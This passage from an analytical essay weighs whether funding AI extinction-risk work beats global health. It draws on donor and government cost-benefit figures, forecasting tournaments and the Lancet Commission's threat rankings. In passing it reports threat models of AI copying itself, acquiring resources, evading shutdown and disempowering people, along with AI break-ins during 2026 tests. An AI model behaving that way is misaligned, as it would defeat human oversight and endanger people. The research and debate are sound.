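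On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the argument appeared under its subtitle, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, one reader objected that AI risk is neither neglected nor tractable. The reader said that AI companies, universities and some governments already take it seriously, and that nobody can research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment on that. The reader's second point goes too far, since researchers have already learned something from harmful goals and hidden reasoning in existing models. But none of the argument's steps covers how much good more work would do, so a person can accept them all and still not know whether to fund any of it.

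*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* does not put a number on the risk. It starts from the premises that AI will change life faster than anything before it and that such change is hard to steer, and concludes that the result could be very bad for people. That conclusion is easy to believe, but the argument, like the one about asteroids, gives no reason to put one possible disaster ahead of another.

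### What a dollar has to achieve

Nanda's threshold does supply a number, so we can compare it with the cost of saving lives in other ways. If we count only the people now alive, the sum is:

expected lives saved = people alive × chance of extinction × share of that chance removed

A 1 per cent chance of eight billion deaths comes to 80 million expected deaths. Work that cut the risk by a hundredth, from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

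Global health charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars. In figures last updated in November 2025, GiveWell (2021) puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets. In 2025 GiveWell directed $427 million to charities and expected it to save 86,000 lives, or about one for every $5,000, although some of the money went to programmes with other aims.

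At $5,000 a life, saving 800,000 people would cost $4 billion. A donor who counts only present people should therefore pay up to $4 billion to remove a hundredth of a 1 per cent extinction risk, and should choose global health if it would cost more. The limit moves with the size of the risk:

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Lives saved by removing a hundredth of the risk | Most a donor should pay for that |
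|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 8 million | $40 billion |
| 1% | 80 million | 800,000 | $4 billion |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 80,000 | $400 million |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 80 | $400,000 |

A risk of 1 per cent is not a threshold for funding, because the case for spending money on a risk also depends on how much the money would reduce it. Spending on a smaller risk could be worthwhile if it were cheap to reduce, while spending on a 10 per cent risk would be wasted if nobody could do anything about it.

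Todd's guess about tractability implied that each doubling of effort removes about 5 per cent of the risk. Suppose that doubling the effort means spending another $1.85 billion a year for ten years. Manifund expected the main funders to give that much in total in 2026. If the risk is 10 per cent, the extra $18.5 billion saves 40 million expected lives at about $460 each. If the risk is 1 per cent, it saves 4 million at about $4,600 each, which is roughly what it costs to save a life with malaria nets. If a doubling removes only 1 per cent of a 1 per cent risk, each life costs about $23,000. On these rough assumptions, a 1 per cent risk is only about enough to make AI safety as cost-effective as global health.

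Several adjustments would change the comparison, though none by a factor of ten. The cheapest opportunities in global health would run out long before anyone had spent $4 billion, which is more than nine times what GiveWell directed in 2025. In 2023, when the average was about $5,000 a life, GiveWell estimated that its last grants cost around $7,500 a life. At the higher price, saving 800,000 lives would cost $6 billion, which would make it easier for AI work to match global health. But GiveWell's charities mostly save young children, who may have sixty years ahead of them, while a catastrophe would also kill old people. Counting years of life instead of lives would therefore favour global health. GiveWell also calls its own figures "extremely rough", although they are at least based on trials of nets and medicines.

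The sum also doesn't show that a donor should prefer AI to pandemics. If AI risk is 1 per cent and biological risk is 0.1 per cent, a pandemic project has to remove ten times as large a share of its risk per dollar to do as much good as an AI project. Todd thinks pandemics are unusually solvable, so some projects might manage that. Nanda accepts that a reasonable person could agree with both of his claims and still think climate change, global poverty or factory farming is the bigger problem.

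### What a government should pay

Governments routinely pay far more than $5,000 to save a life, so they can justify spending that a donor can't. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the American government's usual cost-benefit rules to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They take their risk estimates for the next hundred years mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. That is 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is the same every decade.

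Such a disaster would kill at least five of every nine people, so each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years. Shulman and Thornley put this at roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then propose ten years of spending on vaccines, protective equipment, a network for detecting new pathogens in waste water, arms control and AI safety. They expect this to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To put a dollar value on that reduction, they use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within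 a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at the lowest figure for the value of a life. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, so they discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year, which roughly halves it.

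| | Cautious inputs | Inputs they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Value of the benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

The cut in risk differs most between the columns, by a factor of five, and it is also the input with the least support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds that fit our present evidence, and say it is plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. One in a thousand is a cut of 0.1 points, which is larger than it sounds because it is about a twentieth of the whole decade's risk. A cut of 0.5 points is more than a quarter. On the cautious inputs, the programme does not pay for itself if the cut is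 below about 0.06 points.

Their pandemic measures have a second justification that doesn't depend on such guesses. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic as bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad happen about once a century. No past AI disaster provides comparable figures for AI safety.

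AI is also a small part of the plan. The listed items add up to about $320 billion. Up to $10 billion of that might go to AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest goes to pandemic defences. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, but private donors now give more each year than the $1 billion the plan would provide, even if Manifund's total for 2026 is a third too high. These donors may already have paid for the cheapest projects.

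A donor who cares equally about everyone gets a different answer from a government that counts only its own citizens. Worldwide, the whole programme would save at least 5 million expected lives at $80,000 each, or 25 million at $16,000 each if it cuts the risk by 0.5 points. Either cost per life is much lower than for road safety but higher than for malaria nets. The AI part might do better than the whole. To match $5,000 a life, its $10 billion would have to save 2 million people, which means lowering the decade's risk by 0.04 points, or about 4 per cent of the AI risk. Under the government's cautious rules, removing about one part in 700 of that risk would justify the spending. So the case for government spending is much easier to make than the case that donors should put AI first.

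### Chances of doing nothing, or doing harm

Averages like these don't show that a safety project will probably make no difference. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a tool that shows this more clearly when comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range of values for each input, such as a project's cost or chance of success. The software repeatedly draws a value from each range and calculates the result, so users see the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

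The tool's sample inputs for a very large project against misaligned AI give it a 97.3 per cent chance of having no effect. It can also backfire, in which case it raises the risk of extinction by 30 per cent as much as a success would have lowered it. Suppose that success cuts the risk by 0.1 points, which is worth 8 million lives, and that 70 per cent of the projects that have any effect succeed. The chances are then:

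| Outcome | Chance | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 97.3% | 0 |
| Success | 1.89% | +8 million |
| Backfire | 0.81% | −2.4 million |

The average is about 130,000 lives saved, which at $5,000 a life would justify spending around $660 million. But a donor who gave causing a death eight times the weight of failing to prevent one would reject the project, because the weighted harm would slightly exceed the benefit. In one user's run of the tool, an AI project had a negative value under nearly all the risk-averse settings.

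Caution doesn't always count against AI safety, though. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* models three types of risk aversion. People who especially want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world should give extra weight to preventing extinction. People who want to be fairly sure that their own gift does some good should prefer malaria nets. A dislike of odds that nobody can measure usually also counts against AI work. A cautious donor therefore has to know which type of risk aversion she has.

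The tool's numbers deserve little weight. In the forum discussion *Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Cost Effectiveness Model*, a member of the team said that users should take all the default assumptions lightly. Another had set the levels of risk aversion from intuition and a Twitter poll. A user noticed that the tool made the large AI project more likely to fail than a small one, and the team agreed that this looked wrong. The more lasting lesson is Rethink Priorities' finding that, even for fairly simple short-term projects, much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. Trimming one optimistic input may therefore change the average a great deal while hardly affecting the typical result.

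### Adding future generations

The figures so far include only people alive today. Counting Bostrom's 10^16 future lives would make the totals far larger, since cutting a 1 per cent risk by a hundredth would save an expected 10^12 of them. Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't use that argument, because it would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny cut in risk. A government that followed it might have to raise taxes sharply and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon vote that government out.

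They also think the argument would add little, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports the most effective projects, and later projects tend to overlap with those. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's prospects, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of spread, which would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. But if a detection network had already halved the chance that a spreading pathogen destroys humanity's prospects, the same laboratories would cut the total by only a quarter of a point.

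Longtermism still affects some choices. Refuges, where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley accept that longtermists may try to persuade the public to pay for refuges, and $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Counting future people also changes how the risks rank. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1 per cent, so a longtermist would move money from preventing nuclear war towards reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

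Thorstad, the critic of the singularity hypothesis and instrumental convergence, challenges the idea that the future adds an astronomical amount. Suppose that humanity has the same chance *r* of being wiped out in every century, and that each century it survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, of surviving the next as well is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

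*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *r*) gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting the new series from the old one leaves *rV* = *v*(1 − *r*), so:

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose that people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave every later century as it was. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. A humanity that survives gets *v* for this century plus the *V* still to come, and *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* is just *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore:

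*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk has cancelled out. When it is high there is more of it to remove, but a rescued humanity won't last as long.

| Risk in every century | Value of the future | Gain from removing a hundredth of this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 century | 0.01 centuries |
| 20% | 4 centuries | 0.01 centuries |
| 1% | 99 centuries | 0.01 centuries |
| 0.01% | 9,999 centuries | 0.01 centuries |

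Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of lives. If a century contains eight billion lives, removing a hundredth of the risk is worth 80 million. At a risk of 1 per cent, this is a hundred times the 800,000 we get by counting only the living, and the $4 billion programme would cost $50 a life. But it is less than a ten-thousandth of the figure based on Bostrom's count. The more dangerous someone thinks every century will be, the less counting future people adds to the benefit. At a risk of 50 per cent a century, it only about doubles the benefit.

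Most longtermists reply that the risk won't stay the same. They think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives, perhaps because it will have settled other planets or because safe AI will protect it from other threats. If the risk falls to *q* after this century, surviving is worth *v*/*q* instead of *v*/*r*, and the gain becomes *fv* × *r*/*q*. With a risk of 1 per cent now and 0.01 per cent later, removing some of today's risk is worth a hundred times as much as it would be if the risk stayed at 1 per cent.

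The reply works mathematically, but it adds a large premise. For humanity to last Bostrom's billion years (ten million centuries), the risk has to fall to around one in ten million a century and stay there. It also has to fall soon, because after ten more centuries at 20 per cent each, humanity would have only an 11 per cent chance of still existing.

Safe AI might bring such a fall in risk, since well-behaved systems could watch for engineered viruses or stop somebody from building a dangerous rival. If so, work on AI safety has an advantage over work on pandemics, because it could lower the risk in later centuries as well as this one. But this argument requires believing that AI is among the greatest dangers now and will later provide almost perfect protection for millions of years. Cappelen and colleagues argued that safety will repeatedly lag behind new AI abilities. If they are right,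 there is less reason to expect lasting safety.

Longtermists don't have to be sure of the premise. If today's risk is 1 per cent and the later risk is one in ten million, giving the premise a 10 per cent chance makes the expected gain about 10,000 times *fv*, nearly all of it from the possibility that the premise is true. At one chance in a million, the premise adds almost nothing.

### Is it fanatical to act on small chances?

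Letting unlikely but enormous outcomes settle a decision leads to a well-known problem. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a magical reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance you give his promise, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call a decision rule "fanatical" if it always ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize above a certain, ordinary good.

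Bostrom's argument is open to this objection because, with 10^16 lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction is worth 10,000 lives. By that reasoning, a donor should prefer it to saving 1,000 people for certain, which many people find absurd. The short argument doesn't have this consequence, because eight billion lives multiplied by one in a trillion is less than a hundredth of a life. Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism therefore has a reason to prefer Nanda's version to Bostrom's, even if she cares about future people.

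Nanda answers that 1 per cent isn't small by the standards of ordinary safety. Even people who reject expected value as a decision rule want the risk of a bridge or plane failing to be far below 0.1 per cent, and few would board an aircraft with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. The US government regularly asks what people will pay to lower their risk of death by one in 10,000, which is the difference between a 1 per cent and a 0.99 per cent chance of extinction. At the government's lowest value for a life, that reduction is worth $700 to each American, or about $230 billion in all.

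Engineers build thousands of bridges, so a better standard will almost certainly save some lives. Extinction, however, can happen only once, and a programme that lowers its probability by one in 10,000 will almost certainly not affect whether it happens. A single donor who gives $5,000 towards the $4 billion programme buys roughly a one-in-eight-billion chance of saving everyone, while the same money spent on malaria nets would probably save about one child. The two donations have the same expected value, but few people would be indifferent between them.

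That doesn't show that the donor who chooses AI is being mugged. One vote rarely decides an election, but people still have good reasons to vote, because many votes together do. Likewise, the $4 billion programme has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing the disaster, though each gift contributes only a tiny share of that chance. Donors who judge gifts one at a time will tend to refuse, while those who see themselves as part of a larger effort may agree, even though the expected value of the gift is the same in both cases.

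The doubtful origin of the 1 per cent is a more serious problem. We know how many people die in car accidents because somebody counts them. Another reader pointed out in the forum discussion of Chappell's argument that if no superintelligence appears in the next decade, someone who gave it a 2 per cent chance and someone who gave it one chance in 50,000 could both claim to have been right. The same reader asked whether we should also give Hinduism, which has 1.2 billion followers and makes claims with very high stakes, at least a 1 per cent chance of being true. Someone else replied that advanced AI, unlike the supernatural, conflicts with no known law of physics, and that companies are spending enormous sums to build it.

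That reply gives a reason to treat AI differently. The argument needs one because nobody can consistently assign a risk of "at least 1 per cent" to everything they can't rule out. If a person gave each of a hundred independent threats a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity this century, the total risk would be 63 per cent.

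## How forecasters and a health commission compare AI with other threats

Someone who gives each of a hundred threats a 1 per cent chance has probably judged them one at a time. Asking the same people to estimate several threats together shows whether they single out AI or find everything alarming. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a large tournament in 2022. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* used some of the results to compare AI with obesity and air pollution on a single scale.

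### The 2022 tournament

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, co-founded the institute. He popularised the term "superforecaster" through research funded by US intelligence, as Anderson (2026) recounts in *Is The World Ending?* For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended just before ChatGPT came out.

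The institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes four stages of forecasting. Everyone first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, and the institute next mixed them in new teams to debate their differences. In the last stage, people read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

Rewarding accurate forecasts about 2100 is hard because nobody will know the answers for decades. The institute paid participants for accuracy on questions that would be resolved soon. On distant questions, it rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say, and it offered prizes for persuasive explanations. These rewards gave participants a reason to understand one another's views, but little reason to be right about 2100.

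The table gives the median chance of each outcome by 2100. Catastrophe means that at least 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive. In the first three rows, the experts specialise in the threat concerned.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
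| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, although the experts' estimate was about eight times as high. Each group's estimate for AI was also roughly five times its estimate for nuclear war. The superforecasters' estimate for AI, though lower, was 38 times their estimate for engineered pathogens, while the experts' was only three times theirs.

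The experts' ranking is less informative than it looks, because AI specialists rated AI and biosecurity specialists rated pathogens. People often choose a field because they are worried about the threat it studies. If AI attracts more worried people than biosecurity does, the estimate for AI will be higher even if the threats are equal. The superforecasters' ranking avoids this problem because the same people rated every threat.

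AI doesn't rank first on every measure. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely than a nuclear one to lead to extinction. Which threat is worse by their estimates therefore depends on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that humanity survives.

The superforecasters' figures imply similar numbers of expected deaths from AI and nuclear war among the eight billion people now alive. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed a tenth of them, expected deaths would be about 44 million from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. If each killed a fifth, the totals would be about 58 million from AI and 69 million from nuclear war. Under the experts' figures, expected deaths from AI are much higher than from nuclear war in both cases. A donor who trusts the superforecasters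 and cares mainly about present people could reasonably put nuclear war first.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The participants exchanged millions of words over four months, but their disagreement about AI barely narrowed. They may not have taken each other's arguments seriously, or they may have expected different things from AI in the next few years. They may instead have agreed about the next few years but disagreed about what would follow, or judged unfamiliar claims by different standards.

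The institute tested these explanations in a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Over about eight weeks in 2023, eleven specialists who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, discussed the evidence and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The answers had to be available by 2030.

By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, while the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The institute had chosen the participants because they disagreed, so these figures don't represent specialists or superforecasters in general.

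One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find evidence by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by about one point.

That is a small effect for a question both sides considered important, but a test can change people's minds a good deal in either direction and still do little, on average, to bring them together. Suppose a worried person would raise her estimate from 20 to 25 per cent if the evidence appeared and lower it to 15 per cent if it didn't. If she thinks the two results equally likely, she expects her estimate to average 20 per cent afterwards, the same as now. If the real chance of finding the evidence is 40 per cent, her average falls to 19 per cent (0.4 ×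 25 + 0.6 × 15), which brings her one point closer to a sceptic whose estimate hardly changes.

The 2026 break-ins are relevant to this crux but don't settle it, because an AI can break into another company's computers without copying itself and escaping shutdown.

The two groups agreed much more about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Some of this agreement comes from counting a wider range of bad outcomes than existential catastrophe. Even so, many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could go badly wrong, but either after 2100 or without causing an existential catastrophe.

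According to the study, one reason argument achieved so little is that the two groups had different standards of evidence. The sceptics treated extinction within a few decades as an extraordinary claim. They expected people to adapt and the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The worried group thought that building something more capable than people, with goals of its own, was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise. More facts about AI won't easily settle a dispute over the burden of proof. A donor can still learn from it that some disagreement about AI risk is about timing. Someone who expects the danger in 2300 has a reason to build up a research field slowly and spend most of the money later.

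### How far to trust a forecast for 2100

By 2025, enough of the tournament's early questions had answers for the institute to check the forecasts. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. On four questions about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given an average probability of under 10 per cent to what happened, and the specialists about 25 per cent. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6 per cent.

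In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

If AI progresses faster than forecasters expected, people have less time to make it safe, so these mistakes are a reason to raise the tournament's estimates of AI risk. How much to raise them is harder to judge. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was. The specialists' better results on benchmark questions also don't show that they were right about the danger, because anyone who expected rapid progress would have done well on those questions, including someone who thought it would be harmless.

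Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases, but nobody has one for human extinction. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that extinction would require events that are either unprecedented or historically very unlikely, so any estimate is deeply uncertain. The research organisation RAND (2024) assessed AI, nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and abrupt climate change under a US law on catastrophic risk, and estimated likelihoods only where it considered this feasible.

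Some of the threats compared with AI have at least a partial historical record. For natural pandemics, the Lancet Commission used a database of 61 major outbreaks since 1600. According to *A mesterséges intelligenciától a néma gyilkosokig* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, moderate outbreaks became much rarer after the 1950s, but the rate of outbreaks that would kill more than three million people at today's population didn't fall. The commission also counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010.

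Even with that record, we have to judge how likely each nuclear close call was to end in war. At the same pace, there would be about 25 more by 2100. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in war, the total risk would be 22 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, it would be 2.5 per cent. There is no comparable record for AI, and a handful of break-ins during tests in 2026 gives us little to extrapolate from.

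Forecasters can't build up a track record on extinction either. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4 per cent and another puts it at 3 per cent, they give survival a 99.6 and a 97 per cent chance. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should therefore favour the first by about 51 to 49 if humanity is still here in 2100. Extinction would be stronger evidence for the second forecast, but almost nobody would be left to compare them.

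The rankings of the threats deserve somewhat more trust than the risk estimates themselves. A superforecaster who distrusts all talk of catastrophe will probably give low estimates for nuclear war and pathogens as well as AI, and comparing the threats removes much of that bias. It doesn't remove a bias specific to AI. The superforecasters' mistakes about benchmarks may reflect such a bias, and correcting it would put AI further ahead.

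People inside AI companies now sometimes give much higher figures. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That is over three times what the tournament's AI specialists gave for the rest of the century. Hubinger has seen four years of progress that they hadn't, but his figure is one person's judgement and, like theirs, has no base rate to support it. It suggests that the 2022 figures may be out of date, but it is weaker evidence of what should replace them.

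Other researchers don't always distinguish between the two groups when they quote the tournament. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the tournament's forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3 per cent. That was the specialists' median, and readers who see only that figure will miss how far apart the two groups were.

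### How the Lancet Commission chose its threats

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published its findings in October 2026 after three years of work. Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, led the commission with Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*. Murray's institute is best known for estimating how much ill health each disease causes in each country, and the commission tried to make similar estimates for the future.

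The Lancet Commission defined a threat as a large cause of future health loss that policy could change, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. Social conditions and behaviour could therefore qualify as well as diseases and disasters. The commission started with several hundred candidates and arranged them in a pyramid with four tiers. The top tier contains two threats that could cause extinction by 2100, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI. The next contains 15 threats that each account for more than a billion avoidable years of lost healthy life between 2025 and 2100, and the lower tiers contain less serious threats.

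The commission measured threats in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. Covid-19 caused roughly 500 million DALYs, so a billion is about twice the harm of that pandemic. For each threat, the commission used the past experience of different countries to estimate the gap between a plausible worst future and a plausible best one. It then multiplied that gap by the probability of the threat to get an expected value.

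Obesity already exists, so there is little doubt about its probability. The commission had no past global catastrophes from AI or nuclear war to draw on, so it used the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament for those threats.

| Threat | Expected avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (billions of healthy years) |
|---|---|
| Obesity, poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
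| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 |
| Unhealthy ageing | 8.26 |
| Conventional armed conflict | 7.71 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |
| Collapse of international health aid | 1.50 |

The commission also gives a figure of 133 million avoidable deaths for nuclear war, but Portfolio explains that this is an expected value and that an actual war could kill far more people. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) says the commission's figures can't be added up because they overlap. For example, someone saved from smoking may later die of a condition linked to obesity, and dirty air from burning fossil fuels counts towards both climate change and air pollution.

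The commission's omissions affect the ranking too. It left out heart disease and some cancers because they already receive a lot of attention and money, which roughly accounts for neglectedness. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because both are very unlikely before 2100, and because nobody could do anything about a supervolcano with present technology. "Mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, has no entry of its own because it doesn't exist yet. But Portfolio reports that the commission counted the deliberate creation of mirror life under AI.

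### Loss of control under another name

The AI entry's name, "malicious use", is misleading because one of the three dangers it covers requires no human malice. AI could help somebody design a biological weapon, it could disrupt hospitals, banks, elections or weapons systems, or people could lose control of it. For this last danger, the news site Common Dreams quotes the commission's description of "agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence" that might seek to disempower or eliminate people as a step towards other goals. The commission's report, written mainly by people who study health, describes the same route to catastrophe as Carlsmith.

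The commission thinks policy can reduce the other two dangers. Governments could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and could set stricter rules for computer security. It says ordinary policy can hardly affect loss of control. But its measure is supposed to count only losses that policy can prevent, and the commission left out supervolcanoes partly because nobody can prevent an eruption. If the commission is right about loss of control, most of that danger doesn't belong in the 10.4 billion.

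A defender could answer that technical alignment research might work where regulation doesn't. That may be right, but then the figure for AI depends on that research succeeding, and the evidence on tractability showed that nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is.

Donors can also learn less from the AI entry because it is so broad. The commission lists only naturally occurring pandemics as a separate threat, so a disease designed with AI counts under AI. The report therefore can't help anyone choose between AI and engineered pandemics, the two problems closest in priority on 80,000 Hours' list. The commission also mentions AI-controlled nuclear weapons in its accounts of both extinction threats.

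### Extinction against air pollution

Air pollution is one of the 15 threats in the second tier. It kills people every year, and researchers can measure how much health improves when a country cleans up its air. The commission put AI in a higher tier, although AI may never cause a catastrophe.

Expected values allow such a comparison, but the result depends on whose probability is used. The commission's nuclear figures imply about 70 healthy years lost per death (9.35 billion divided by 133 million). At that rate, the death of ten billion people would mean losing 700 billion healthy years. The expected loss from extinction caused by AI would be 2.8 billion healthy years using the superforecasters' probability of 0.4 per cent, and 21 billion using the AI specialists' 3 per cent. Smaller AI disasters would add to both totals.

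These sums are only a rough check because they assume that good policy could prevent the whole loss, but the commission's 10.4 billion lies between them. AI would rank below conventional war and not far above climate change at the lower figure, and second only to obesity at the higher one. Months of argument failed to reduce the forecasters' disagreement about AI, which is large enough to move AI through most of the list.

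The evidence also differs in quality. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* notes that the estimates for AI are theoretical, since no malicious AI event has yet been global in scale, while those for obesity draw on more data. Before the launch, CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast page from an American think tank, called malicious AI a "wildcard". A table that lists 10.4 next to 23.1 does not show that one figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

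Relying on data can produce the opposite mistake. The commission's figure of 1.89 billion for climate change is the difference in harm between 4.4 and 1.8 degrees of warming, and it comes mainly from heat and air pollution. It leaves out mass migration, rising seas, drought and war between states, because nobody had reliable enough models of them. The AI figure includes scenarios that nobody can model either, because forecasters estimated their probability. AI looks more than five times as bad as climate change partly because the commission accepted guesses for AI but mostly required models for climate change.

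If the 10.4 billion figure is exactly right, and clean-air rules could almost certainly save two billion healthy years, work on AI would have to remove about a fifth of the avoidable danger to do as much good. The commission's table measures scale but not cost, so a cheap air filter could still do more good per dollar than either. A related editorial in *The Lancet* says the aim was to encourage action and "not to rank threats".

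The measure also leaves out what Bostrom thought was worst about extinction, the loss of future generations. DALYs count the health that living people lose, so people who are never born add nothing to the total. According to Dockrill, better education reduces the commission's projected burden partly by slowing population growth, since a smaller population has less ill health. By the same accounting, extinction in 2050 would prevent all the illness of the following fifty years, though the commission does count the deaths themselves as a huge loss.

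Putting extinction in a tier of its own partly makes up for this. If the commission had sorted its list only by healthy years lost, obesity would have come first and AI fourth. By placing AI and nuclear war above obesity, it treated extinction as worse than the count of healthy years lost can show. That judgement is reasonable and many people share it, but it doesn't follow from the figures. The figures also don't show how likely extinction must be before a threat belongs in the top tier. Asteroids fell below that threshold and the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent for AI was above it, but the threshold could be anywhere in the wide range between them. People who accept the separate tier will rank AI and air pollution differently from people who go by total healthy years lost, even if they agree on every probability.

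### What severity scores leave out

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to compare 24 kinds of AI risk with one another. They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. They rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, highest at 21.5 per cent, followed by competition between developers.

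Here "catastrophe" means something much smaller than it did in the tournament. A million deaths were enough, whereas the tournament's threshold was a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. A financial loss of $100 billion also counted, as did civilisation-scale damage to society. But even at $7 million a life, the lowest figure in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, a million deaths would be a loss of $7 trillion, seventy times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm. Extinction and a $100 billion loss both get the top score of five, so the scale can't show which risks threaten humanity's survival.

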